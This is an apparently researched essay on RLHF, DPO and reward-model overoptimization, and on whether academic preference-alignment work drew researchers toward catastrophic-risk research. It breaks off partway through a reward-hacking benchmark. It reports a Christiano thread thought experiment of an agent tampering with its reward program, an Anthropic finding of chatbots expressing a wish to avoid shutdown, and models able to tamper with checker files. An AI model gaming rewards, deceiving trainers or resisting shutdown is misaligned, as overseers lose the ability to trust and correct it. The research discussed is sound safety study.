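# Did academic work on RLHF and DPO lead researchers to study catastrophic AI risk?

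## RLHF, DPO and the question of where they led

Preference alignment means training an AI model to produce outputs that people, or models standing in for them, prefer. For language models, the programs behind chatbots, the two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Companies use them to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Many university researchers began working on them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

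Some of the people who developed these methods were worried that future AI systems might escape human control or help someone do harm on a mass scale. AI safety researchers disagree about whether academic work on RLHF and DPO led more people to study these risks. Some think it did, others think it diverted effort into improving products under the name of "alignment", and others think the academics who ended up studying catastrophic risk would have done so anyway.

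### How RLHF works

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. For many tasks, nobody can write down a rule for the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used human comparisons instead. A contractor watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A second program learned to predict those choices, and its predictions served as the reward. People judged less than 1% of the first program's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of one person's time was enough to teach a new behaviour such as a backflip. Researchers had trained programs from comparisons before, but on much simpler tasks.

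Language models came later. A language model first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is a different thing from being useful to the person typing. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI narrowed that gap for its model GPT-3. They called the result InstructGPT and built it in three steps:

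1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers gives six pairs to learn from, and ranking nine gives 36. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score.
3. The language model answered fresh prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model so that its scores rose.

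In the second step, every pair of answers adds a penalty, or loss, to the reward model's total:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The σ term is the predicted chance that a person picks the answer the contractor picked. If that answer scores 1 point higher than the other, the chance is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the chance is about 0.27 and the loss about 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. Christiano and colleagues compared the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

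The third step has a goal of its own:

expected reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over the answers the model now gives, of the logarithm of each answer's present probability divided by its probability under the starting model. It is zero if nothing has changed. An answer that has become twice as likely contributes log 2, about 0.69, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.07 points of reward. A large β keeps the model close to the starting model.

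The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement and has seen only certain kinds of text. With enough optimization, the language model will find odd answers that score well but that nobody would want. Researchers call this reward-model overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Anyone who trains a model with RLHF meets this problem, which is a large part of why people hope such training might interest researchers in larger dangers.

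The method worked well enough to change the industry. OpenAI's labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group of contractors, who followed OpenAI's instructions and worked on prompts from OpenAI's customers. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

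### How DPO lowered the cost

OpenAI reported that running RLHF on the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations a second). But OpenAI already owned GPT-3 and could hire 40 contractors. A university group without these advantages also had to keep several models in memory at once and manage a training process that often became unstable.

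In May 2023 a Stanford team removed most of this. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known mathematical result about the RLHF goal above. For any reward r, the model that best meets the goal gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then divides by a constant so that the probabilities sum to one. Solve that for r, and the reward equals β times the logarithm of the new probability over the old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when one compares them. The language model's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward model's scores, and the loss for one pair becomes:

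loss = −log σ(β log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

In this formula, π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The two logarithms then differ by log 4, about 1.39, and with β at 1 the predicted chance that a person picks the preferred answer is 0.8. The formula has the same shape as the reward-model loss, including the σ, but doesn't use a reward model.

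DPO also removes the reinforcement learning. It needs only a starting model, a file of comparisons and ordinary supervised training, and the model doesn't have to generate new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues used published comparisons, including 170,000 dialogues from the AI company Anthropic, and worked with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They used GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, in place of most human judges. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to a human-written summary about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. These are modest margins on small models, and the team left open whether the method would hold up on much larger ones. DPO appealed to small laboratories because it did about as well as PPO with almost no tuning.

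One failure in the same paper shows how hard RLHF was to reproduce outside a company. The team tried a public model that others had trained with PPO on the Anthropic dialogues, but found no setting where it beat the same model before that training. Two years later, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still listed simpler implementation and steadier training as DPO's advantages over RLHF.

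Inexpensive methods explain how academics could join in, but not what the work was for. The early papers give both safety and practical reasons. Christiano and colleagues presented learning from preferences as a step towards addressing concerns that an AI system's objectives might not match human values, and Paul Christiano has since said that he took up RLHF partly to prompt work on its deeper flaws. Ouyang and colleagues called RLHF a building block in several proposals for aligning systems more capable than people. In the same passage they said that, for their customers' tasks, spending on alignment was currently more cost-effective than training larger models. A student could have taken an interest in InstructGPT for either reason. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described RLHF as both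 a technique for studying alignment and a practical tool for deployed systems, and asked researchers to examine how the two relate.

### What counts as catastrophic-risk research

Catastrophic-risk research is work aimed at preventing AI from causing mass harm, through loss of human control or through grave misuse, such as using AI to help make a biological weapon. It is narrower than "AI safety", though people disagree about how much narrower.

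Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, compared two conceptions of the field. Under what they call the Safety Conception, the field includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. Under the Catastrophic Conception, it deals mainly with disasters that future systems might cause. They found that many safety researchers and organisations talk about the field in the narrower way, but they argued for the wider conception, partly because a field's boundary affects who counts as an expert and whom policymakers consult. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reached a similar view after reviewing 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They worried that defining the field by human extinction would shut out people who work on safety for other reasons.

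The definition of AI safety can determine in advance whether RLHF and DPO led researchers into the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list both methods among the ways of preventing harm from current systems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh include work on training language models to follow instructions from human feedback in their table of influential safety contributions. Under this wide definition, an academic who publishes on DPO already works on AI safety. That definition may well be better for attracting allies to the field, but testing whether researchers moved requires a narrower one, limited to catastrophic risk.

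Even the narrow definition is hard to apply, because it depends on researchers' aims and many topics serve more than one. Examples include reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the safety tradition to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines that could end humanity, and then to a 2016 research agenda that included both topics. Yet two students could run nearly identical experiments on reward hacking, one because a chatbot pads its answers and the other because a far more capable system might cheat in the same way and do real damage. Sorting papers by keyword would group their work together, but sorting by stated purpose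 might not. *Whose Safety?* (2026) treats published research as the place where definitions of safety are put into practice, which is a good reason to check how papers were sorted before trusting any total.

### Three views of where the work led

People who hold the gateway view think preference alignment brought in academics who would not otherwise have studied catastrophic risk. They argue that RLHF gave these academics a concrete problem to publish on, and that its failures then made the worry about catastrophic risk believable. A researcher who has watched a reward model's scores rise while the answers got worse has seen a small-scale example of an AI system pursuing the wrong goal.

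People who hold the diversion view think that the work drew effort, and the word "alignment", towards making products better. A researcher can write a DPO paper that raises a chatbot's rating, and so makes it more useful, without ever thinking about loss of control. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* notes that many people concerned about existential risk strongly criticise the approaches of OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind these methods.

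The complaint about the word "alignment" is weaker than the complaint about effort. In a forum thread titled *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, one commenter denied that anybody had taken over a term with a clear meaning, and said the safety community had defined it badly from the start. The commenter suggested "AI existential safety" for work on preventing human extinction. If that is right, an academic who calls a DPO paper "alignment" is using the word loosely, as many others did before.

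On the common-cause view, the academics who moved into catastrophic risk did so for reasons unrelated to preference alignment. They were already worried about AI, or its progress alarmed them, and RLHF was the research topic available to them. *Mind the Gap!* describes effective altruism, a movement that treats preventing existential risk as a moral priority, as a heavy influence on the direction of AI safety. Someone who came through that movement might well write a paper on RLHF and then one on AI deception without the first leading to the second.

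The views come apart most clearly in what one should find in people's records.

| Evidence | If the gateway view is right | If the diversion view is right | If the common-cause view is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' later topics | Authors with no earlier interest in risk turn to it more often than similar researchers who never worked on preferences | Authors stay with preference tuning or turn to general ability | Authors who turn to risk had written about it before, or turn to it no more often than similar researchers |
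| Careers | Newcomers go from preference work to safety teams and institutes | Authors join teams that improve commercial models | People with earlier safety ties join safety teams, whatever method they studied |
| Fellowship intake | Safety fellowships admit many people whose first contact with the field was RLHF or DPO | Few applicants come from preference work | Most fellows had safety contacts beforehand, or came because of AI's progress |
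| Self-reports | Researchers credit a failure they met while tuning models | Researchers describe their work as improving models and rarely mention catastrophe | Researchers credit earlier reading, friends or the shock of a new model |

Different views can be true of different people, so the evidence may well support more than one. The useful question is how many people each view describes.

### Why dates alone cannot settle it

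Timing alone cannot show whether work on RLHF led researchers to study catastrophic risk. RLHF papers multiplied after ChatGPT, and if research on catastrophic risk then grew too, ChatGPT could have caused both increases. It showed academics what preference training could do, and it showed them and the public how capable language models had become. Even a researcher who read about RLHF and began to worry about AI in the same month might have done both because of ChatGPT.

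The order of one person's papers is also weak evidence. A student might publish on preference learning first and catastrophic risk later because the first led to the second, or because they were already worried about risk and started with the easier project. To tell whether DPO work led academics to risk research, we need to know how many would have moved anyway. If 10 of every 100 academics who published on DPO later took up catastrophic risk, but so did 10 of every 100 similar academics who never worked on DPO, then working on DPO made no difference.

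The diversion view also depends on what researchers would otherwise have done, which its supporters can overlook. Someone who spent 2024 improving a chatbot's summaries but would otherwise have worked on translation took no effort away from catastrophic-risk research, though calling the work "alignment" may have made that word less clear. Totals can also mislead, since the number of papers on catastrophic risk can grow every year while their share of all alignment papers falls.

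The adoption of DPO can't by itself show whether preference research led people to study catastrophic risk, because GPT-4 was already out when the Stanford team wrote their paper, which used it as a judge. Anyone who began with DPO in the summer of 2023 had also had the chance to try GPT-4. DPO made preference work cheaper without making AI systems visibly more powerful, so without GPT-4, a rise in risk research among the groups that adopted it would have been hard to blame on alarm at a new model. Separating the two influences requires knowing what individual researchers had written and whom they knew before they worked with a preference dataset, and what similar researchers did without one.

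## What safety researchers argued RLHF work would do

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and led its language-model team for part of that time. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, he published a defence of the work, and other safety researchers argued with him in the comments. He had expected from the start that RLHF might fail on very capable systems, and he said he built it to "facilitate and motivate work on fixes". Much of the gateway view follows from that remark, although Christiano was defending his own choice of project and did not predict how many academics would change topic.

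### Why build a method that may fail

Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to train it on people's judgements of what its actions would lead to, which is the idea behind RLHF. He saw two problems. Consequences are hard to judge, and a system might behave well until it is strong enough to act against its overseers too quickly for them to stop it, which safety researchers call a treacherous turn. He didn't know whether either problem would prove fatal before AI had transformed society.

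Christiano had possible fixes in mind. In iterated amplification, AI assistants help a person judge work that is too hard to judge alone. In debate, which his colleague Geoffrey Irving wanted to try, two models argue and a person picks the winner. Like RLHF, these methods learn from expensive human judgement, so nobody could test them until RLHF worked. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers Christiano spoke to, and many alignment researchers, thought such training was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they were not interested in what would go wrong if it succeeded.

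Christiano also argued that if nobody has built RLHF, a warning that it will fail in some unfamiliar way convinces few people, and even fewer if they already have plenty of everyday misbehaviour to fix. Building the system would also show which warnings were right. He thought the safety community took weak arguments too seriously, and that researchers would learn more from a working system than from reasoning about one in advance.

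*What just happened?*, a retrospective on the field's turn towards practical experiments, treats Christiano's public writings as the main arguments that changed the alignment community's outlook. That community was already worried about AI, so its change in outlook doesn't show whether the same arguments, or the experiments that followed, reached computer scientists who had never heard of it.

Other defenders of RLHF gave reasons that had nothing to do with recruitment. Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), imagined a company training one powerful model on a wide variety of tasks with human feedback, and argued that this would probably end with AI taking over. A reader asked why, in that case, safety-minded people worked on RLHF. The reply, apparently Cotra's own, gave three reasons:

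- Human feedback is better than training on automated rewards, such as winning games or proving theorems, and hoping that the model generalises well enough to be helpful. Working on it could move the culture of AI companies away from those rewards.
- Methods such as debate need human feedback to work fairly well before anyone can test them.
- Human feedback gives a realistic baseline, so that researchers can tell whether a cleverer scheme actually does better.

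The same reply, written in 2022 before most academics had started working on RLHF, advised safety researchers against spending much more time refining plain human feedback, for example by getting more out of each comparison. DPO, which came a year later, was this kind of refinement. So at least one defender of the early RLHF work already saw little safety value in the kind of improvement academics were about to pursue.

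### From a working method to a change of topic

For Christiano's argument to support the gateway view, four things have to happen:

1. Somebody turns RLHF into a method that ordinary researchers can use.
2. The people who use it run into failures.
3. Some of those failures resemble the ones that would make a powerful system dangerous.
4. Researchers who notice the resemblance change what they work on.

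RLHF did become a working method, but it might have done so without safety researchers. Christiano thought somebody would have developed it sooner or later. When a commenter concluded that his work had therefore made no difference, he answered that doing things sooner matters, since most science and engineering has its effect that way. That is fair, but it limits the credit safety researchers can take. If companies would have built RLHF a year or two later for commercial reasons, then academics would have encountered its failures anyway, and early safety work only made this happen a year or two sooner.

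The objection Christiano found most compelling was that the methods he hoped to build on top of RLHF mostly worked badly on GPT-3, so safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied approaches that suit small models. He had expected debate and similar schemes to give interesting results on Curie, a smaller model in the GPT-3 family, and he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. This objection applies especially to universities, which mostly work with small models. A student who noticed a serious flaw in RLHF in 2023 may not have had a model large enough to test the proposed fixes.

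Some critics argue that RLHF hides the failures people need to see, because training on human judgement removes behaviour that looks bad but leaves bad behaviour that looks fine. A company might then feel safe without having fixed the underlying problem. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF. They can also give a model a weak judge, see whether it learns to fool that judge, and have a stronger judge check the results, which makes realistic failures easier to produce. He doubted that people without RLHF would have been forced to find deeper solutions, because they had plenty of other quick fixes to try. These are good replies for researchers who look for failures, but an academic who uses RLHF to raise a benchmark score has no reason to set up a weak judge and will mostly see an improved model.

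It is harder to establish that laboratory failures resemble the dangerous ones. Christiano wanted laboratory versions of the dangerous failures, such as an agent that cooperates until it can seize control of its own reward. One commenter objected with a thought experiment. Alice trains an agent in a world that contains the program handing out its reward, and the agent learns to tamper with that program. She changes the program to punish any obvious step towards tampering, and the tampering stops. Bob points out that a future system would also gain useful knowledge by exploring, without planning to tamper, so they add a reward for exploration. The agent now behaves well for a long time while its scores climb, until in a single episode it tampers and collects an enormous reward. Alice and Bob have a convincing demonstration of a treacherous turn, but they may also have shown that rewarding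 exploration makes agents more capable. The commenter feared that the closer a demonstration came to the real danger, the more it would help people build dangerous systems.

Christiano answered that a weak system needs to share a future system's kind of motive for turning on its overseer, but not its abilities. He expected that studying several weak systems that overpower weak overseers would teach researchers a good deal about stronger ones, though not everything. If he is right, an academic with modest equipment can contribute, which supports the gateway view. The commenter's objection matters most for demonstrations that need new techniques, and much academic work on reward models doesn't need them.

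Some alarming behaviour may not come from RLHF. In an Anthropic experiment, chatbots expressed a wish to avoid being shut down. One commenter suspected this was because RLHF makes models better at imitating characters who pursue goals. Another pointed out that models without RLHF behaved almost the same way once they were large enough. A researcher who took up safety after reading about the experiment would have been responding at least partly to an effect of model size, as the common-cause view predicts.

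RLHF can also reassure people. In a later discussion on *genericmodel's shortform*, a forum thread, one participant was encouraged that few "crazy RLHF hacks" had appeared and that models had kept steadily to a pleasant character. The participant added that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, behaved as if it cared about human values even in situations far from its training. Another participant disagreed, citing OpenAI's GPT-4o and the first version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. A participant who thought that good behaviour had generalised better than people expected in 2022 judged the evidence to be worth about one bit, enough to double the odds of the view it supports. People who had followed AI risk for years drew different lessons from the same models, so there is little reason to expect that all the academics who tuned them would become worried.

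Even a researcher who sees the resemblance may carry on as before, since the same failures also make commercial chatbots worse. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 academics try preference tuning, and half of them meet a failure that they can't tune away. If a fifth of that half think the failure could matter in a far more powerful system, and a tenth of those people change topic, 10 people move. Ten people might be worth having in a field as small as catastrophic-risk research, but they are 1% of those who started, and they would be hard to distinguish from people who would have moved anyway.

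### Whether RLHF sped up AI progress

Critics of RLHF also say it made models more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous capabilities closer. Christiano thought the effect was small. In early 2023 he believed RLHF wasn't very important to companies' income, because training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought that holding RLHF back would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would then come more abruptly.

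Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that he was very confused by this, since ChatGPT had just succeeded and RLHF was, in his view, roughly its only difference from GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI capabilities, beyond what GPT-3 had attracted, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of that to RLHF. He said he had argued for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI, and that its defenders had doubted it. They had also told him that nobody else was likely to do the work if they didn't, which was hard to reconcile with the later claim that it was bound to happen.

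Christiano noted that ChatGPT also differed from GPT-3 in other ways. OpenAI had trained it to hold a conversation with ordinary users and had made it easy for them to try. The public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved, and Christiano thought people would have caught up by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He had seen head-to-head comparisons of two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which learned from examples, and text-davinci-003, which learned through RLHF. They suggested real but modest differences. He thought a chatbot that had learned only from good dialogues would have caused much the same stir.

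Habryka disagreed, and thought that examples were a much clumsier way to stop a chatbot from saying embarrassing things. Microsoft soon released its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which was openly hostile to some users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had tuned it without RLHF, and Habryka took this to mean that the next-best method had given Microsoft a product it couldn't sell. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Sydney is only weak evidence for Habryka's view, because his argument depends on a guess about Microsoft's methods.

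Part of the disagreement over the $10 billion was about definitions. Habryka was counting all AI investment in 2023, including large companies' internal spending, and guessed the total was $200 billion to $500 billion. He thought about half of that could vary with circumstances, and that half of the variable part, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on whether products succeeded. Ten billion is 8% to 20% of that, which Habryka thought was reasonable for the most successful AI product so far. Christiano had assumed a narrower definition. Once he understood the wider one, he said he would probably accept that ChatGPT had raised investment by $10 billion, or 2–5% of the total.

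They then estimated how much sooner the extra investment would bring AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can). Christiano estimated that 2–5% more investment would bring it forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for ChatGPT's other effects, he put the delay from not releasing it at one to four weeks. Habryka put it at 8 to 16 weeks. He thought companies would aim much of the new money directly at AGI, so each dollar would speed up its arrival three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment. He also allowed for the chance that ChatGPT had greatly changed the race between companies. He worried most about the number of companies now competing, because he expected a race between Google and Microsoft to make regulation harder. Another commenter thought those two companies might welcome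 rules that hurt their smaller rivals.

These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, or four to eight weeks on his figures. In a footnote added much later, Christiano guessed that all his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Both men were multiplying one rough guess by another, but they agreed that the effect came through a company's product. The academics who took up RLHF after ChatGPT can't have caused ChatGPT, so the case against their work depends on what they did with their time and on whether cheaper methods such as DPO later helped companies, which neither man estimated.

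RLHF may also have sped up progress by giving people a reason to build larger models. Dario Amodei, who managed Christiano at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, has said that the whole reason for scaling up language models was that the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. He agreed with a fellow founder that they had also wanted to forecast AI trends so that people would take them, and safety, seriously. Christiano thought the strongest argument that safety researchers had done harm was that they had helped to train language models at all, and he didn't count this against RLHF. If Amodei's account is right, it is hard to separate RLHF from the training of those models, because RLHF was part of the motive for scaling them up.

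### RLHF work and the word "alignment"

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano defined an aligned AI system as one that is trying to do what you want it to do. On that definition, a chatbot that starts following instructions it used to ignore has become slightly better aligned, and an academic who brings this about has some grounds for calling the work alignment. Critics object that researchers can learn little from such gains about systems that could overpower people. Some think that training on human judgement is impractical for powerful AI, and that work on RLHF hides this and weakens what should be a firm consensus among safety researchers.

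Christiano didn't accept that the approach must fail. He wrote that almost all the arguments against it apply to systems above human level, and that nobody has shown how far above. He considered it an open question whether a model would learn to deceive its trainers despite simple precautions. He thought the existing arguments made this plausible but couldn't justify being 90% sure of it.

He did agree with the critics about the label. He wrote that people should reject "a vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and that each project needs its own argument for why it addresses an important failure. He gave examples of work that he thought could pass this test:

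- preventing rare failures when even one would be very costly;
- getting correct answers in areas where the people supervising a model can't easily judge them;
- fixing cases where a model seems to know something that it isn't telling its users;
- building small laboratory examples of the failures that could one day kill people.

A paper that makes a chatbot's summaries more popular fits none of these without a further argument, and a higher score on an alignment benchmark can't supply that argument if the score rises with a model's general ability anyway. Christiano's test is demanding, but it is practical for sorting academic papers because it classifies them by the failure each one addresses, whether or not the title mentions alignment.

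Some safety researchers asked whether they should work on RLHF at all. In a discussion under a short post by Sam Marks, who works on AI alignment, one participant tentatively argued, while mostly deferring to others, that AI companies would develop RLHF anyway because they needed it for their products. On this view, safety researchers should spend their limited time on problems that RLHF wouldn't solve, such as a model that learns to win people's approval without doing what they want. Someone who wasn't an active researcher replied, agreeing with this as a general rule but making an exception for unusual projects that companies might not try, such as an attempt by the safety organisation Redwood Research to make a reward model's errors extremely rare. This person added that a decade earlier people had despaired of ever writing human values into a reward function, and counted it as progress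 that companies now expected to use human feedback.

If academics followed the same advice, those already worried about catastrophic risk would skip ordinary preference tuning and work on its unsolved problems. Most of those still working on DPO would have other interests, and according to the gateway view, these are the people whose minds the work would change.

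## Research on reward-model overoptimization and reward hacking

Since 2022, researchers have published a series of connected experiments on overoptimization. We can use them to test the gateway view by checking who ran each experiment and why they said they ran it.

### Measuring overoptimization

Measuring how true quality falls while a reward model's score rises takes many human judgements, which are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), all at OpenAI, avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing the human judges with a reward model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. It judged pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of those judgements to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The proxies played the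 part that a company's reward model plays in ordinary RLHF. The researchers then optimized a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers were improving.

They measured how far the optimized model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the two. They compared two optimization methods, reinforcement learning with PPO, as in InstructGPT, and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score is selected, without any retraining of the language model. The KL divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing among 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9, so d is about 2.4.

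Both methods produced a hump. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed this formula:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the improvement over the starting model, so R(0) = 0. The number α sets how fast the answers improve at first, and β sets how fast the gains disappear. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.1. At d = 2 the gold score is 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6. It peaks at d = 5, where it is 2.5, drops back to 1.6 at d = 8 and returns to zero at d = 10. Beyond that point the answers are worse than if nobody had optimized at all. (These are round numbers for illustration. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take roughly 200 billion answers per prompt.)

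For reinforcement learning, a different formula fitted better:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The logarithm grows slowly, so the decline is more gradual. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, the score peaks at about 1.36 when d ≈ 2.7 and returns to zero at d ≈ 7.4. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also moves a model much further for the same gain, so a given d doesn't mean the same amount of optimization under the two methods.

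The team settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 to see whether it still held, which makes the fit more convincing than a curve drawn through finished data. They also found that:

- β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger reward models could take more optimization before the answers got worse.
- A proxy that had seen fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance, whatever its size.
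- A language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimized about as much as one with 1.2 billion.
- The KL penalty in the RLHF goal, which is supposed to prevent the problem, worked like stopping the training early. It gave no better answers at any given distance, although the team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues thought two effects were involved. A proxy's scores contain random error, so a search for high scores partly selects answers that were scored too high by chance. This wastes effort but doesn't make answers worse. Answers get worse when the search reaches ones unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. The team had seen optimized models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

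They also described a failure that their experiment couldn't produce, in which a model deliberately manipulates its reward model. They thought their models were too weak to do this but that later ones might not be, and warned that the formulas might then break down. The paper therefore measures ordinary overoptimization and only discusses this more dangerous failure. The experiment also uses a gold model in place of human judges, so it can't show what happens when people are wrong about which answer is better.

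### What universities did with the problem

A year later, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), at Cambridge and University College London, tested a remedy in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They rebuilt the OpenAI experiment from public components, using a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion, and a gold model with 7 billion. Because human judges often disagree, they also ran a version in which they reversed a quarter of the gold model's preference labels.

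They trained five proxies on the same data, changing only the random starting point, and distrusted answers on which the five disagreed. They combined the scores in three ways: the plain average, the lowest of the five, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Suppose the proxies give one answer the scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher average, 3 against 2.5, because one proxy overrated it. The second wins under the lowest-score method, 2.5 against 2. It also wins under the variance method, because the first answer's scores have a variance of 4, and a penalty weight of 0.5 lowers its score to 1.

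With best-of-n sampling, the two cautious methods eliminated overoptimization. Their final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than with a single proxy, or up to about 75% higher with the reversed verdicts. With PPO, the methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times larger, which made the answers noticeably worse. The five proxies shared their data and their pretrained starting model, so the methods would not have caught a mistake that all five made. Coste and colleagues left tests with larger models and fresh human feedback to others.

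An ensemble of five reward models takes up more memory than one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a more memory-efficient version, a single reward model with three output layers. Under standard PPO, the paper reproduced the pattern in which quality rises and then falls as optimization continues, and its method reduced the fall.

DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They came from Stanford, the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the University of Texas at Austin, and Rafailov had also led the original DPO paper. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different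 loss functions to the same comparisons. For each method they tried seven values of the penalty weight β from the RLHF goal, and they had GPT-4 judge the summaries.

With all three methods, performance rose and then fell. When the penalty was weak, models often did best after a quarter of the training data and got worse from there. OpenAI's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about as well, so the fit isn't strong evidence for that formula. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, and the largest barely deteriorated when trained with IPO. The smaller models also relied more on length as a sign of quality. Correcting for length didn't prevent the deterioration and may have made it worse.

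Rafailov and colleagues attributed the decline to the answers that the comparisons leave out. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and one judge preferred the first to the second while another preferred the second to the first. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of those two answers' probabilities. If the starting model gave them equal probability, a model that gives each of them 50% has the same loss as one that gives each 10% and the third answer 80%, even though nobody judged the third. Real prompts have an enormous number of possible answers, so training can shift probability towards text that no person has rated.

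*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the size of the language model hardly mattered in OpenAI's experiments, but that the larger model overoptimized less in the DPO experiments. These results are consistent because a DPO model is its own reward model, so making it bigger improves both the language model and the reward model. A university group working with a billion-parameter model will probably run into overoptimization sooner than a company will. Academics with modest equipment are therefore well placed to see the problem, which supports the gateway view.

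Researchers are still refining the formulas. The OpenAI paper found no clean rule for how the number of comparisons affects the result, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes up that question. An answer would help anyone with a labelling budget. The question has become a technical problem in its own right, and a researcher can work on it for years without studying catastrophic risk.

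### From cheating on a task to wider misbehaviour

Later experiments moved from learned reward models to automatic checks. In mathematics and programming, a company can reward a model whenever its program passes a set of tests, without using human preferences. The model can then find ways to pass without solving the problem, which is the plainest form of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats overoptimization and this kind of cheating as closely related and argues that they pose new kinds of risk in large models. Grouping them makes sense, but someone who tunes chatbots with DPO doesn't necessarily learn about coding agents that cheat.

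In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), mostly at the University of Michigan, built a small test of how reward hacking starts. They gave models an arithmetic puzzle, in which the goal was to reach a target from a set of numbers, and the file that checks the answer. A model could solve the puzzle or tamper with the files. Training rewarded models for passing the check, and the researchers separately measured whether the arithmetic was right.

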